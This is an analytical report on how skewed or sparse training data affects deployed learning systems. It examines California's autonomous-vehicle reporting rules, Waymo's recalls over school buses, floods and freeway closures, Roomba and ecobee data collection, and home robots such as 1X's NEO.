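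Companies with the best figures have been among the harshest critics of the measure. After the 2019 results, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Cruise's founder Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, and suggested that regulators and companies review large amounts of raw video instead. The DMV's spokesman also cautioned at the time that companies test in different ways, places and conditions, and the agency repeated in 2026 that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

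Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, found some of the companies' objections valid but others "disingenuous", because the companies were not properly explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Ward's count supports McPherson. The companies wrote 312 descriptions for 6,584 events, an average of one for every 21 events.

Even if companies counted disengagements consistently, the count would be a weak guide to crashes. Ward cites a study of the reports up to January 2017 that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. A company could therefore eliminate many disengagements without making its cars much safer.

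### Customers' cars are outside the reports

The reports cover only systems at Level 3 or above, in which the car drives itself under at least some conditions. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the reports leave out the billions of miles Tesla's customers have driven with it. Tesla has held a California testing permit, but for 2019 it reported only one 12-mile autonomous trip near its headquarters, with no disengagements.

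Waymo's and Nuro's figures are a poor substitute for data from customers' cars, because their test drivers are trained and the companies decide where they go. The reports therefore can't show how often an ordinary owner has to take over, or whether owners take over more often in places that contribute little training data.

Some Tesla owners log and share their FSD disengagements. CBT News' *Data reveals that Tesla's FSD capabilities are still years away* compares about 8,000 miles of these logs with Elon Musk's claim that version 13 went five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. It concludes that the logs contradict his claim, but gives no rate for either version. It also calls the data limited and imperfect, though more transparent than anything Tesla had released.

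The sample equals only about 5% of Nuro's test mileage in 2025, or 0.0004% of the miles North American owners drove with FSD in Hardware 4 cars in the first ten months of that year. If FSD's true rate were one necessary intervention every 400 miles, the logs would contain about 20, and chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from 260 to 650 miles per intervention. That might be precise enough to cast doubt on a fivefold improvement, if the logs covered both versions well, but not to detect a modest difference between, say, California and Colorado.

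A larger sample would still be self-selected. People who log their drives are probably more enthusiastic about the technology, or more suspicious of it, than the average owner. They may record frightening trips and forget dull ones, and each of them decides which interventions were necessary. The logs also probably contain few miles from places where owners don't trust FSD.

Comparing owners' logs with the state's reports would be a mistake for the same reasons. Drivers in Tesla's European city tests may have taken over roughly 100 times as often as Nuro's drivers did in 2025, but Tesla's test routes were deliberately difficult, so the ratio is very weak evidence of which system drives better.

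### The rules since April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV replaced its rules, and the State Assembly's paper confirms that companies no longer have to file disengagement reports. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set out what they must report instead, along with their crashes:

| Report | What it covers | Who files it |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, monthly; deployed Level 3 cars, quarterly |
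| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | Driverless tests, monthly; deployed Level 4 and 5 cars, quarterly |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 m/s or more, on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph | All tests, monthly |
| Miles driven | Autonomous miles on public roads | Tests, monthly; deployed cars, quarterly |

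Some of this is a clear improvement for anyone studying distribution shift. Reports from test cars must give the time of each system failure and its coordinates to within about 11 metres, so a researcher can look up the city, road and weather. Companies must choose the cause from set categories. They must report every system failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened. For hard braking, they must also state what the system identified as the reason, with "no recognized object" as an option, which should help to identify false alarms.

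However, the new definition could miss the failures most relevant to this report. If a car misjudges an unfamiliar kind of junction and the driver takes over, nothing has necessarily malfunctioned, because the sensors and software may have worked as designed with a model that had learned the wrong thing. The rules do include situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and "software issue" is one of the causes, so a cautious company might report such a case, but another might not. Under the old rules, the takeover counted if safety required it, whether or not anything had malfunctioned.

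Test companies still report miles by car and permit rather than by road, city or weather. Researchers will know precisely where the failures happened, but they will have to estimate how much driving took place there.

The reporting rules are less strict for privately owned cars. Their makers must report system failures and immobilisations, but can leave out the date, time and location, the details needed to study unfamiliar conditions. The rules still don't cover Level 2 systems, but calling a system Level 2 doesn't necessarily exempt it. They apply to cars "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, and California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the agency may judge this from the company's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news.

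The new reports cover deployed robotaxis, which the old ones left out. *AB3061*, a 2024 bill in the California Legislature, would have gone further and required reports of their disengagements. According to the State Assembly's paper, the DMV had known about stranded robotaxis only through social media and news reports. When a power cut on 20 December 2025 put out San Francisco's traffic lights, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Training data would contain very few examples of a city full of dark signals. But many of those stops might not count as immobilisations even now, because the cars eventually finished their trips, and the rule covers only cars that a person has to drive or retrieve.

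TechCrunch's *How do you issue a ticket to a robotaxi?* reported that people at autonomous vehicle companies kept calling the new data requirements "burdensome", although some were pleased that the annual reports were ending. The DMV can also now restrict where a company drives without suspending its permit, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

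Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The DMV does not appear to have published any results by early December. The last disengagement reports end in November 2025, so there may never be a public count of takeovers for most of the nine months in between.

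## Waymo's recalls, from a fleet without private owners

Waymo owns all of its robotaxis and decides which cities they serve, which roads they use and when they stay parked. No customer can refuse to share data or switch the system off in heavy rain. Waymo has still recalled its driverless fleet repeatedly since 2024, though it should have far less trouble than Tesla if owners' choices are the main reason driving systems encounter unfamiliar situations. It also describes the faults in more detail in its filings than Tesla does.

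### What still changes when the company owns the cars

Waymo keeps changing where it drives. California's DMV approved wider operating limits on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, and The Robot Report listed 16 more cities where Waymo planned to launch or expand its service. By late 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. NHTSA counted 672 affected cars in a June 2024 recall, and the recalls of November 2026 cover 4,488.

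A company that owns its fleet can prepare for such moves by deliberately collecting data, as Boston did when it sent its road inspectors everywhere. Waymo sent test cars to Tokyo to learn local traffic patterns. Before it opened freeways to paying customers, it drove millions of test miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads to gather enough examples, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

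Testing can still miss rare events. If a certain kind of road closure turns up once in a million miles, a test programme of 500,000 miles has about a 61% chance of never encountering it, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about twice a week.

The recalls are easy to confuse. Two of them concern freeway closures, and one of those covers 3,871 cars, close to the 3,791 in the recall for flooded roads. These are the dates and numbers for the main ones:

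| Recall | Incidents | Filed | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates (25E034) | 16 collisions, December 2022 to December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 |
| School buses (25E084) | 12 police citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 1 event, 20 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Freeway construction zones (26E035) | 13 entries, 11 April to 18 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 |
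| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 11 events, 1 October to 9 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Manual traffic control | 1 collision | 19 November 2026 | Apparently 4,488 |

A single recall can have several dates. NHTSA says Waymo reported the construction-zone recall on 12 June, but the first version of the form is dated 17 June and the amended version 2 July.

For the oldest recall in the table, Waymo had finished updating its cars by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it decided to call the update a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The company attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. A chain across a driveway is both rare and thin enough to be hard for sensors to pick up, so that wording is consistent with nearly every explanation.

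### School buses and a rule about getting out of the way

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for one and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then went down the other side past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025.

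In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to software features that stop its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, these features could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way. The first known case occurred on 22 September.

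This is good evidence that a design rule was at fault and that a change in another part of the software triggered the failure. It does little to show that the cause was a situation too rare in the training data, because the cars had not behaved this way before the August release. Training data could still have played a part if the new prediction method was a learned model. A model trained mostly on public buses, which usually pull away after a few seconds, might expect a school bus to do the same. Waymo gave no details about how it built or trained the predictor.

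Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of no collisions.

But the violations continued. Austin's school district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents and complained that the software updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one incident, the car drove on while a student was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that officials counted at least five incidents after the update. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo took 12 days to install it. The company thought the fix was sufficient and refused a request from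 Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A later incident in Austin had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was facing the other way across a five-lane road. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

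The November fix may well have worked here, because the car stopped and stayed stopped until a remote agent answered. The agent made the decisive mistake, but the software also seems to have been uncertain about a school bus with flashing lights in good weather. More varied examples of buses could help. Waymo could also change the rule that lets the car proceed after one remote answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

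Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A model that imitated Austin's drivers could therefore learn to pass school buses even from representative recordings, though nothing in Waymo's filing suggests this happened.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to check whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The earlier investigation had documented violations in both Atlanta and Austin, but the later incidents with published details happened in Austin.

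Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the cars were still breaking the law near children, but the fix may have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there have been roughly 36 weeks of school since. If the fix had done nothing and the fleet had stayed the same size, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If the true share were 60%, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. To tell whether the fix partly worked or failed, NHTSA would need the number of incidents and ideally the number of school buses the cars encountered.

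### A flooded road in Texas

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio (Quartz, 2026) came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to the report, the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water.

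The filing therefore best supports a planning error, in which the software had the relevant information but selected the wrong action, rather than a failure of detection alone. A programmed rule could have caused the error, such as one that made the car slow down without stopping for any standing water. Engineers would have had a reason to write such a rule, because most wet patches are shallow and stopping for every one on a fast road could cause a crash behind the car.

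The rarity of floods in Waymo's data may still be an underlying cause. San Antonio was on The Robot Report's list of planned launches only a few months earlier, so Waymo had probably recorded few floods there. A car's sensors can detect the surface of the water but not how deep it is, and a model needs examples of deep water to learn the signs. Waymo could help settle this by publishing the car's estimate of the depth. If the car estimated that the water was shallow, the fault lay in what it had learned or what its sensors could measure, but if it estimated that the water was deep and drove in anyway, the fault lay in planning.

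The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this bug, unlike the one with school buses, was not new. The cars may have behaved this way for four years before one reached a road where it mattered. Waymo had not developed a final remedy when it filed, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one.

### Freeway closures in the spring

Thirteen incidents on three days led to the first recall for freeway construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

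The incidents came in groups, perhaps because the cars all run the same software. A confusing closure might fool one human driver in fifty, but if one Waymo handles it wrongly, each one that arrives afterward may do the same until someone intervenes. The 13 incidents may therefore come from only a few different mistakes, as with Tesla's repeated failures at the same spots in its European tests.

Waymo attributed the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error. The second could come from a shortage of examples, and Waymo said without qualification that it occurred in the six Phoenix cases. However, the Phoenix closures were planned, so an up-to-date map might have kept the cars off those ramps even if the model had never seen such a sign.

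Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents and again on 19 May. S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reported that the May pause was for work on both construction zones and flooded roads, which helps to explain why the two recalls are often confused. Waymo's first filing for the construction recall described the remedy vaguely (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). According to the more specific July version, an update that began on 16 June improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

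The remedy changed so many things at once that its success would not have revealed the cause. A more informative test would have been to retrain the recognition model on extra closures and keep the planner, sensors and maps the same.

### The November recalls and California's restriction

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Waymo reported eight such events between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November it updated the software so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). None of these events involved a collision or injury.

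California's DMV restricted Waymo on 11 November, before the company filed the recall. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard. Kelety reports that the agency pointed to three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. These were probably among the first eight events rather than the three on 9 November. In another incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

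The order applies only in California, but Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas in all. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem.

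According to the recall filing, as quoted by Wilkins, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition and planning are again both possible causes. Of all Waymo's recalls, the two for freeway closures fit the rarity explanation best, because closures make up a small share of freeway driving and vary a great deal in their signs, cones and lane layouts. A fix based on the closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area could easily fail to cover a different arrangement, and the cars did fail again after both updates. But Waymo has not published how many closures its training data contain or how many its cars passed through correctly. Without the second number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June update reduced the failure rate.

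The other November recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car had interpreted the officer's signals correctly, so this looks like a planning error, because it should have kept following the instruction after losing sight of the officer. Such moments must be rare in any fleet's recordings, but a simple rule that a stop signal applies until someone cancels it could also fix the problem. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

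### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Waymo's interim remedy for floods and closed freeway lanes was to tighten its limits on where its cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio event, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In November, it stopped driving on freeways altogether.

Keeping cars out of a situation works even if nobody knows how badly the model performs in it. In the earlier example of a fleet that had never recorded snow, an analyst who ignored snow and rescaled the other weights got an error rate of 3.5%. That figure was misleading because the cars would still drive in snow. If the company keeps them out of snow, clear weather makes up 72% of use and rain 28%, so 3.5% is correct and the company no longer needs the missing snow examples.

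Owning the whole fleet makes such restrictions much easier to apply. Waymo applied its flood restrictions to all 3,791 cars on the same day, whereas Tesla still had not updated 1.4% of its recalled cars more than a year and a half after the Autopilot recall. Waymo can also send a passenger by another route, while a private owner may have bought a driver-assistance feature specifically for freeway trips.

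Restricting service to avoid a situation depends on predicting it. Forecasts give some warning of floods, and road agencies schedule many closures, but a school bus can stop on almost any residential street. A company can avoid some of those encounters by suspending service when children travel to and from school, as Texas authorities asked, but it would lose many ordinary trips. Excluding all freeways to avoid a few closed lanes has the same drawback.

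Cars that stay off freeways also record no freeway closures, so the gap in the data can persist. The California restriction covers driverless operation, so Waymo can apparently still test on the state's freeways with a safety driver and collect the recordings it needs. Keeping cars off freeways prevents failures there whatever their cause, so the remedy's success is not evidence that the training data were at fault.

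### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers, and more broadly that they outperform statistically comparable human benchmarks, according to Claims Journal. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but they avoid some of the problems with Tesla's, because no driver decides when to switch the system on or takes over just before a crash. Waymo's cars had also driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, enough to measure fairly common types of crash well.

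Waymo chooses the conditions its cars drive in, and the flood restrictions will make its miles somewhat easier than a human taxi driver's. That is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 95%. In the earlier Tesla example, avoiding every difficult mile only halved the crash rate. Waymo's claimed rate is a twentieth of the human one, so the same effect would still leave a tenfold difference. A poor choice of benchmark could explain some of the remaining difference, but the cars are probably much safer than human drivers on the roads they use.

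NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating the collision with a child in Santa Monica. NHTSA reported that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A careful driver might already have slowed down because of them, but an average crash rate cannot show whether one would have.

A good average is also compatible with serious failures in rare situations. Suppose a car has 5% of the human crash rate on almost all of its miles, but 20 times the human rate on one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is

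$$0.9999\times0.05+0.0001\times20\approx0.052$$

or 5.2% of the human rate. The rare miles barely affect the average, so Waymo could be right about its safety record while regulators were also right to keep its cars off the freeway.

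## Robot vacuums and smart thermostats

There is much less public evidence about how household devices fail than about how driving systems fail. Regulators investigate driving systems closely because a car's mistake can kill someone, while a robot vacuum that fails to recognise a shoelace usually gets stuck and a thermostat with a poor forecast makes a room a little too cold. There is better information about how the data from household devices are collected.

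### The homes behind the Roomba's camera

iRobot's J series Roomba vacuums use a front-facing camera and a learned model to recognise obstacles. Training that model requires many pictures of real floors. iRobot says the pictures it sent out for labelling came from employees and "paid data collectors" rather than from customers.

The public learned about this supply of images because some leaked. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review revealed that workers labelling Roomba images had shared at least 15 of them in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. Nearly a dozen people who had collected data for iRobot between 2019 and 2022 then contacted the magazine. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot recruited some of them through Betabound, a website where volunteers sign up to test products.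 They ran a test vacuum several times a week for several weeks, received a gift card worth $30 to $120, and had to return the vacuum.

People who accept those terms probably differ from the average buyer. The magazine describes beta testers as often more tech-savvy than other consumers. One tester was a software engineer who had tried out more than 50 products, and another worked in IT for a bank and ran his own servers at home. These two felt strongly enough to contact a journalist, so they may not be typical of testers.

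The consent agreement introduced another skew. iRobot said it encouraged participants to remove anything they considered sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot worked. That was sensible for privacy, but a vacuum also needs to recognise crawling babies and underwear on a bedroom floor. If testers followed the advice nine times out of ten, children would appear in the images a tenth as often as in similar homes without it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* reports that one leaked image showed a young boy sprawled on the floor, so testers didn't always follow the advice.

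The images went from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers and then to outside companies such as Scale AI, which hired contractors to label them. In one 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in pictures of home interiors. According to an IBM blog post, some of the workers who posted images were asking for help identifying objects. Labellers presumably need help most often with unusual objects, so the objects with the fewest examples may also have the least reliable labels. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the leak.

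iRobot's method has an advantage over relying on customers, because a company that recruits its own data collectors can choose homes that fill gaps. In late 2022, for example, iRobot was recruiting testers specifically in Germany. It could in principle have looked for homes with dark carpets, large dogs or a lot of clutter, much as Boston sent its road inspectors to every district. iRobot has not published enough about the participants' homes to show how varied they were.

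If iRobot's account is right, customers' choices did not skew these images. Its statement covers only the images it shared with labellers, so it does not rule out other uses of customers' data. Most of the robot vacuum companies that answered the magazine's questions in 2022 also said they did not train on customers' data, although Ecovacs called the source of its training data "confidential". *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024) drew attention to Ecovacs' use of recordings from its vacuums. Customers' recordings should cover a wider range of homes than a few recruited testers can, but they come only from customers who agree to share them.

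MIT Technology Review was investigating privacy and did not measure how often the vacuums missed obstacles. Even if a vacuum failed in an unfamiliar home, the training images might not be the cause. Many robot vacuums detect stairs by bouncing infrared light off the floor, and a black rug can reflect so little of it that the robot treats the rug as a drop. More pictures of black rugs would not fix this, because it results from a sensor limit and a programmed rule. A useful test would place the same objects on the same kinds of floor in homes like the testers' and in quite different homes, then compare how often the camera model missed them in each group before and after iRobot added training images from the different homes.

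### Who buys a smart thermostat, and who donates its data

The evidence is much better for the homes behind smart thermostat data. ecobee, a Canadian company, started its Donate Your Data programme in 2015. Every five minutes, the company's thermostats record the temperature setting, the actual temperature, humidity, motion and how long the heating and cooling run. Owners can choose to share these records anonymously with researchers, and more than 200,000 now do, according to *How ecobee’s Voluntary Donate Your Data Program is Playing a Role* (Gill and Arcilla, 2026). Researchers use the data to train models of how homes heat up and cool down. The programme does not show what data ecobee uses for its own products.

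Who buys the devices is the first source of skew in the data. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, about 4% of detached houses had a smart thermostat in 2015, compared with 1% to 2% of homes in larger apartment buildings. Detached houses were therefore roughly three times as likely to be able to contribute data, before anyone asked for consent.

Meier, Ueno and colleagues (2019), in *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?*, compared 8,575 donors' homes with a national survey of about 6,000 homes that the EIA had designed to be representative:

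| Characteristic | Donors' homes compared with the survey |
|---|---|
| Floor area | 4% larger on average |
| Age of home | Similar |
| Type of home | Mostly single-family |
| Region | Somewhat fewer in the Northeast |
| Number of occupants | Similar, except for one-person homes |
| Heating | Different, because ecobee's thermostat did not fully support electric resistance heaters and heat pumps |
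| Income | Not recorded, but probably higher |

They concluded that donors' homes matched American single-family homes surprisingly well. Donors' homes look less typical when the comparison includes apartments. *U.S. Smart Thermostat Adopters through the Lens of Diffusion of Innovation Theory* (Jung, 2025) found that 38.5% of donors who connected their thermostats between 2014 and 2016 had homes larger than 2,500 square feet, compared with 32.8% of those who connected them in 2021 and early 2022. The national figure for 2024 is 23%, according to the EIA's *Household demographics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026). So the skew has shrunk as the product has spread, but large homes are still overrepresented.

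Importance weighting can easily correct a difference of that size. Each large home among the later donors would count as 0.70 of a home and each smaller one as 1.15. A skew in income is harder to correct because ecobee doesn't record income, so nobody can calculate the weights.

Even the recorded details are unreliable, since owners enter them themselves. In one Michigan sample, the average home had 1.19 occupants, less than half the national average of 2.52. Many of those owners had probably left the question blank, because Jung got an average of 2.83 for the later group after removing homes that listed no occupants. In Jung's data, 41.5% of the later group's homes were also listed as built before 1950, which is hard to reconcile with Meier and colleagues' finding that donors' homes were about as old as other homes. Weighting the data by these answers could easily make the sample less representative.

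The heating gap matters more for some uses than for others. If a thermostat can't control electric baseboard heaters, its maker doesn't need data from homes that have them, because its model will never run there. But a grid operator that used the same data to predict electricity demand across a state would miss some of the homes that use the most electricity in winter.

### Consent as a second filter

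According to ecobee, a home with one of its thermostats joins the research data only if the owner finds the donation setting in the app and switches it on. By mid-2018 the donation programme had about 50,000 thermostats, while 5 to 10 million American homes had an internet-connected thermostat of some make, so donors were at most about 1% of owners.

The effects of the two filters multiply, like those of the steps between the street and a driving model. If owners in detached houses were one and a half times as likely to donate as owners in large apartment buildings, detached houses would be 4.5 times as likely to end up in the data, rather than three times.

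Trust may affect both who buys a smart thermostat and who agrees to share its data. In a 2026 survey by the thermostat maker Copeland, 73% of smart thermostat owners were confident that manufacturers use customer data responsibly, compared with 58% of homeowners without one, according to Contracting Business' *Copeland Study Links Smart Thermostat Adoption With Rising Privacy Concerns*. People who distrust the makers may not buy the product, or owning one may make people more trusting. Either way, owners asked to donate data are already more trusting than other homeowners, and those who agree are probably more trusting still.

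Donors may also be unusually public-spirited. Brewer and Crozier (2025) had to consider this in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* because they were studying whether people cooperate. A fire at a gas storage site left Michigan short of gas during extreme cold in January 2019, and the state sent a phone alert asking households to turn their thermostats down to 65°F. Michigan's donors lowered their settings by an average of 1.1°F compared with donors in four neighbouring states. People who give their data to science might well be more willing than their neighbours to put up with a colder house.

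The researchers found little sign that donors were unusually cooperative. If they had been, the researchers' estimate of the response should have been larger than one based on the utility's total gas use, but it was smaller. This is weak evidence, because the utility's total includes factories and other businesses, some of which the utility had directly asked to cut back. People who had bought smart thermostats early also responded much like later buyers. This is evidence against a strong effect from who buys the thermostats, but it does not compare donors with owners who declined to donate their data.

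The mix of donors could still matter, because the response varied widely by county. Households in counties where the Democratic candidate for governor had won more than 70% of the vote lowered their thermostats about twice as much as those in counties where the candidate had won less than 40%. The researchers don't claim that politics caused the difference. But if donors were concentrated in the more Democratic counties, a model trained on their data would overestimate how much the whole state would respond to the next alert.

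Researchers then filter the data again. *Identifying Grey-box Thermal Models with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) started with data donated from 104,693 homes in 51 countries. For its winter experiments, it kept only the 8,884 homes with at least three months of data from the winter studied. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Ecobee Donate Your Data 1,000 homes in 2017*, a public subset, contains only single-family homes in California, Texas, New York and Illinois, so a model trained on it gets no data from apartments.

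### How well the models work in other homes

In *Thermal-GEMs*, Koch, Raisch and Tischler (2026) tested how a model trained on donated data performs in a home it has never encountered. The model used the previous day's records to forecast the indoor temperature for the next hour. They trained one version on a single home and another on a pool of 200 homes, then tested both on 40 others. The pooled version was more accurate in all 40, with average errors 33% to 63% lower. Its advantage was greatest when the models had little or no data from the test home.

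This is fairly good evidence that narrow training data harm a household model, because the thermostats and the type of neural network stayed the same. But the 200 homes also supplied far more data than the single home, so part of the gain may come from quantity rather than variety. Accuracy improved little beyond 64 homes, which suggests that a few dozen homes supply most of the data needed for a one-hour forecast in homes like these.

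The test does not show how the model would perform in the homes of people who don't donate their data. All 40 test homes were single-family homes from the same programme, and the researchers chose them to match the dataset's mix of locations, so the test involved little distribution shift. Koch and colleagues also trained models on British homes and on simulated European ones, but tested each model only on homes from its own dataset. They could not simply have run the ecobee model on the British homes, because it uses readings, such as indoor humidity, that the British data lack.

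The ecobee model's average error was about 0.25°C, so its forecasts could become considerably worse in an apartment before anyone noticed. Even a perfect forecast for the hallway can leave a bedroom cold, because many thermostats measure the temperature only where they are mounted.

Meier and colleagues report that on 28 July 2017, the day of the Texas grid's highest demand that year, air conditioners in 2,131 donors' homes ran hardest at almost exactly the time total demand peaked. The donated data therefore seem to be a good guide to when Texans use their air conditioning, but not to how much electricity it uses, because the thermostats don't record that.

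### What product recalls can show

The closest household equivalent to NHTSA's recall files comes from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 robotic pool vacuums whose batteries can overheat. Another recall covered about 22,000 Aiper pool vacuums that could overheat and short-circuit if the owner plugged in the charging cord incorrectly. 93Q Country's *Recall alert* mentions 17 reports of overheating and one minor burn.

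Neither fault depends on what the machine recognises or how it navigates. CPSC's *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) shows that ordinary vacuums can have the same problem. These battery recalls are therefore not evidence that skewed training data made a household device fail, or that the learned models work well.

Recalls would be a poor way to find such failures. The CPSC's job is to prevent injuries, so a vacuum that drags pet mess across a carpet in one home out of a hundred would probably never lead to a recall, even if all those homes had a type of floor missing from the training images. A heating failure in extreme cold could be dangerous enough to attract the agency's attention, but investigators would need the thermostat's forecasts and commands as well as the furnace's records to tell whether the learned model or a broken furnace was at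 fault.

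## Robots that learn in private homes

A robot vacuum only has to recognise a sock, but a robot that tidies a bedroom also has to pick it up and put it in the right place. To learn that by imitation, it needs recordings of the movements, and the internet has few that a robot can use. Companies developing general-purpose home robots have therefore started recording in people's homes. Some have also tested their robots in homes that were not in the training data, so the evidence is much better than for vacuums.

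### How the robots get their examples

Many recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records its camera images and movements. These recordings suit imitation learning because they contain the exact movements that this robot should make. But each hour of data occupies an operator and a robot for an hour, and someone has to get the robot into the home.

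Filming people as they do chores is much cheaper, but a video of hands folding a towel doesn't contain the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. *RDT2* describes a compromise in which people used a hand-held device to demonstrate household tasks, producing more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations.

A company that has sold robots can also record data in its customers' homes, where the robots have to work. But it has to sell robots before it has the data to train them well.

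### NEO and its first customers

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, is trying this with NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. The company began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. NEO can do some chores by itself. For others, a remote operator at 1X can take control, but only with the owner's permission, and owners can put parts of the home off limits. These sessions also produce training data. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, an operator controlled everything it did. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the newspaper that the company could not improve the product without customers' data.

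The subscription costs $5,988 a year, about 7% of the median US household's income before tax, so the first homes NEO records will probably be richer and larger than average. Even smart thermostats, which cost far less, are found disproportionately in large homes. In the US, 23% of homes are larger than 2,500 square feet. If households in those homes were three times as likely as others to get a NEO, their homes would make up 47% of those in the data. Importance weighting could correct that imbalance, unless a type of home, such as a studio flat, was missing altogether.

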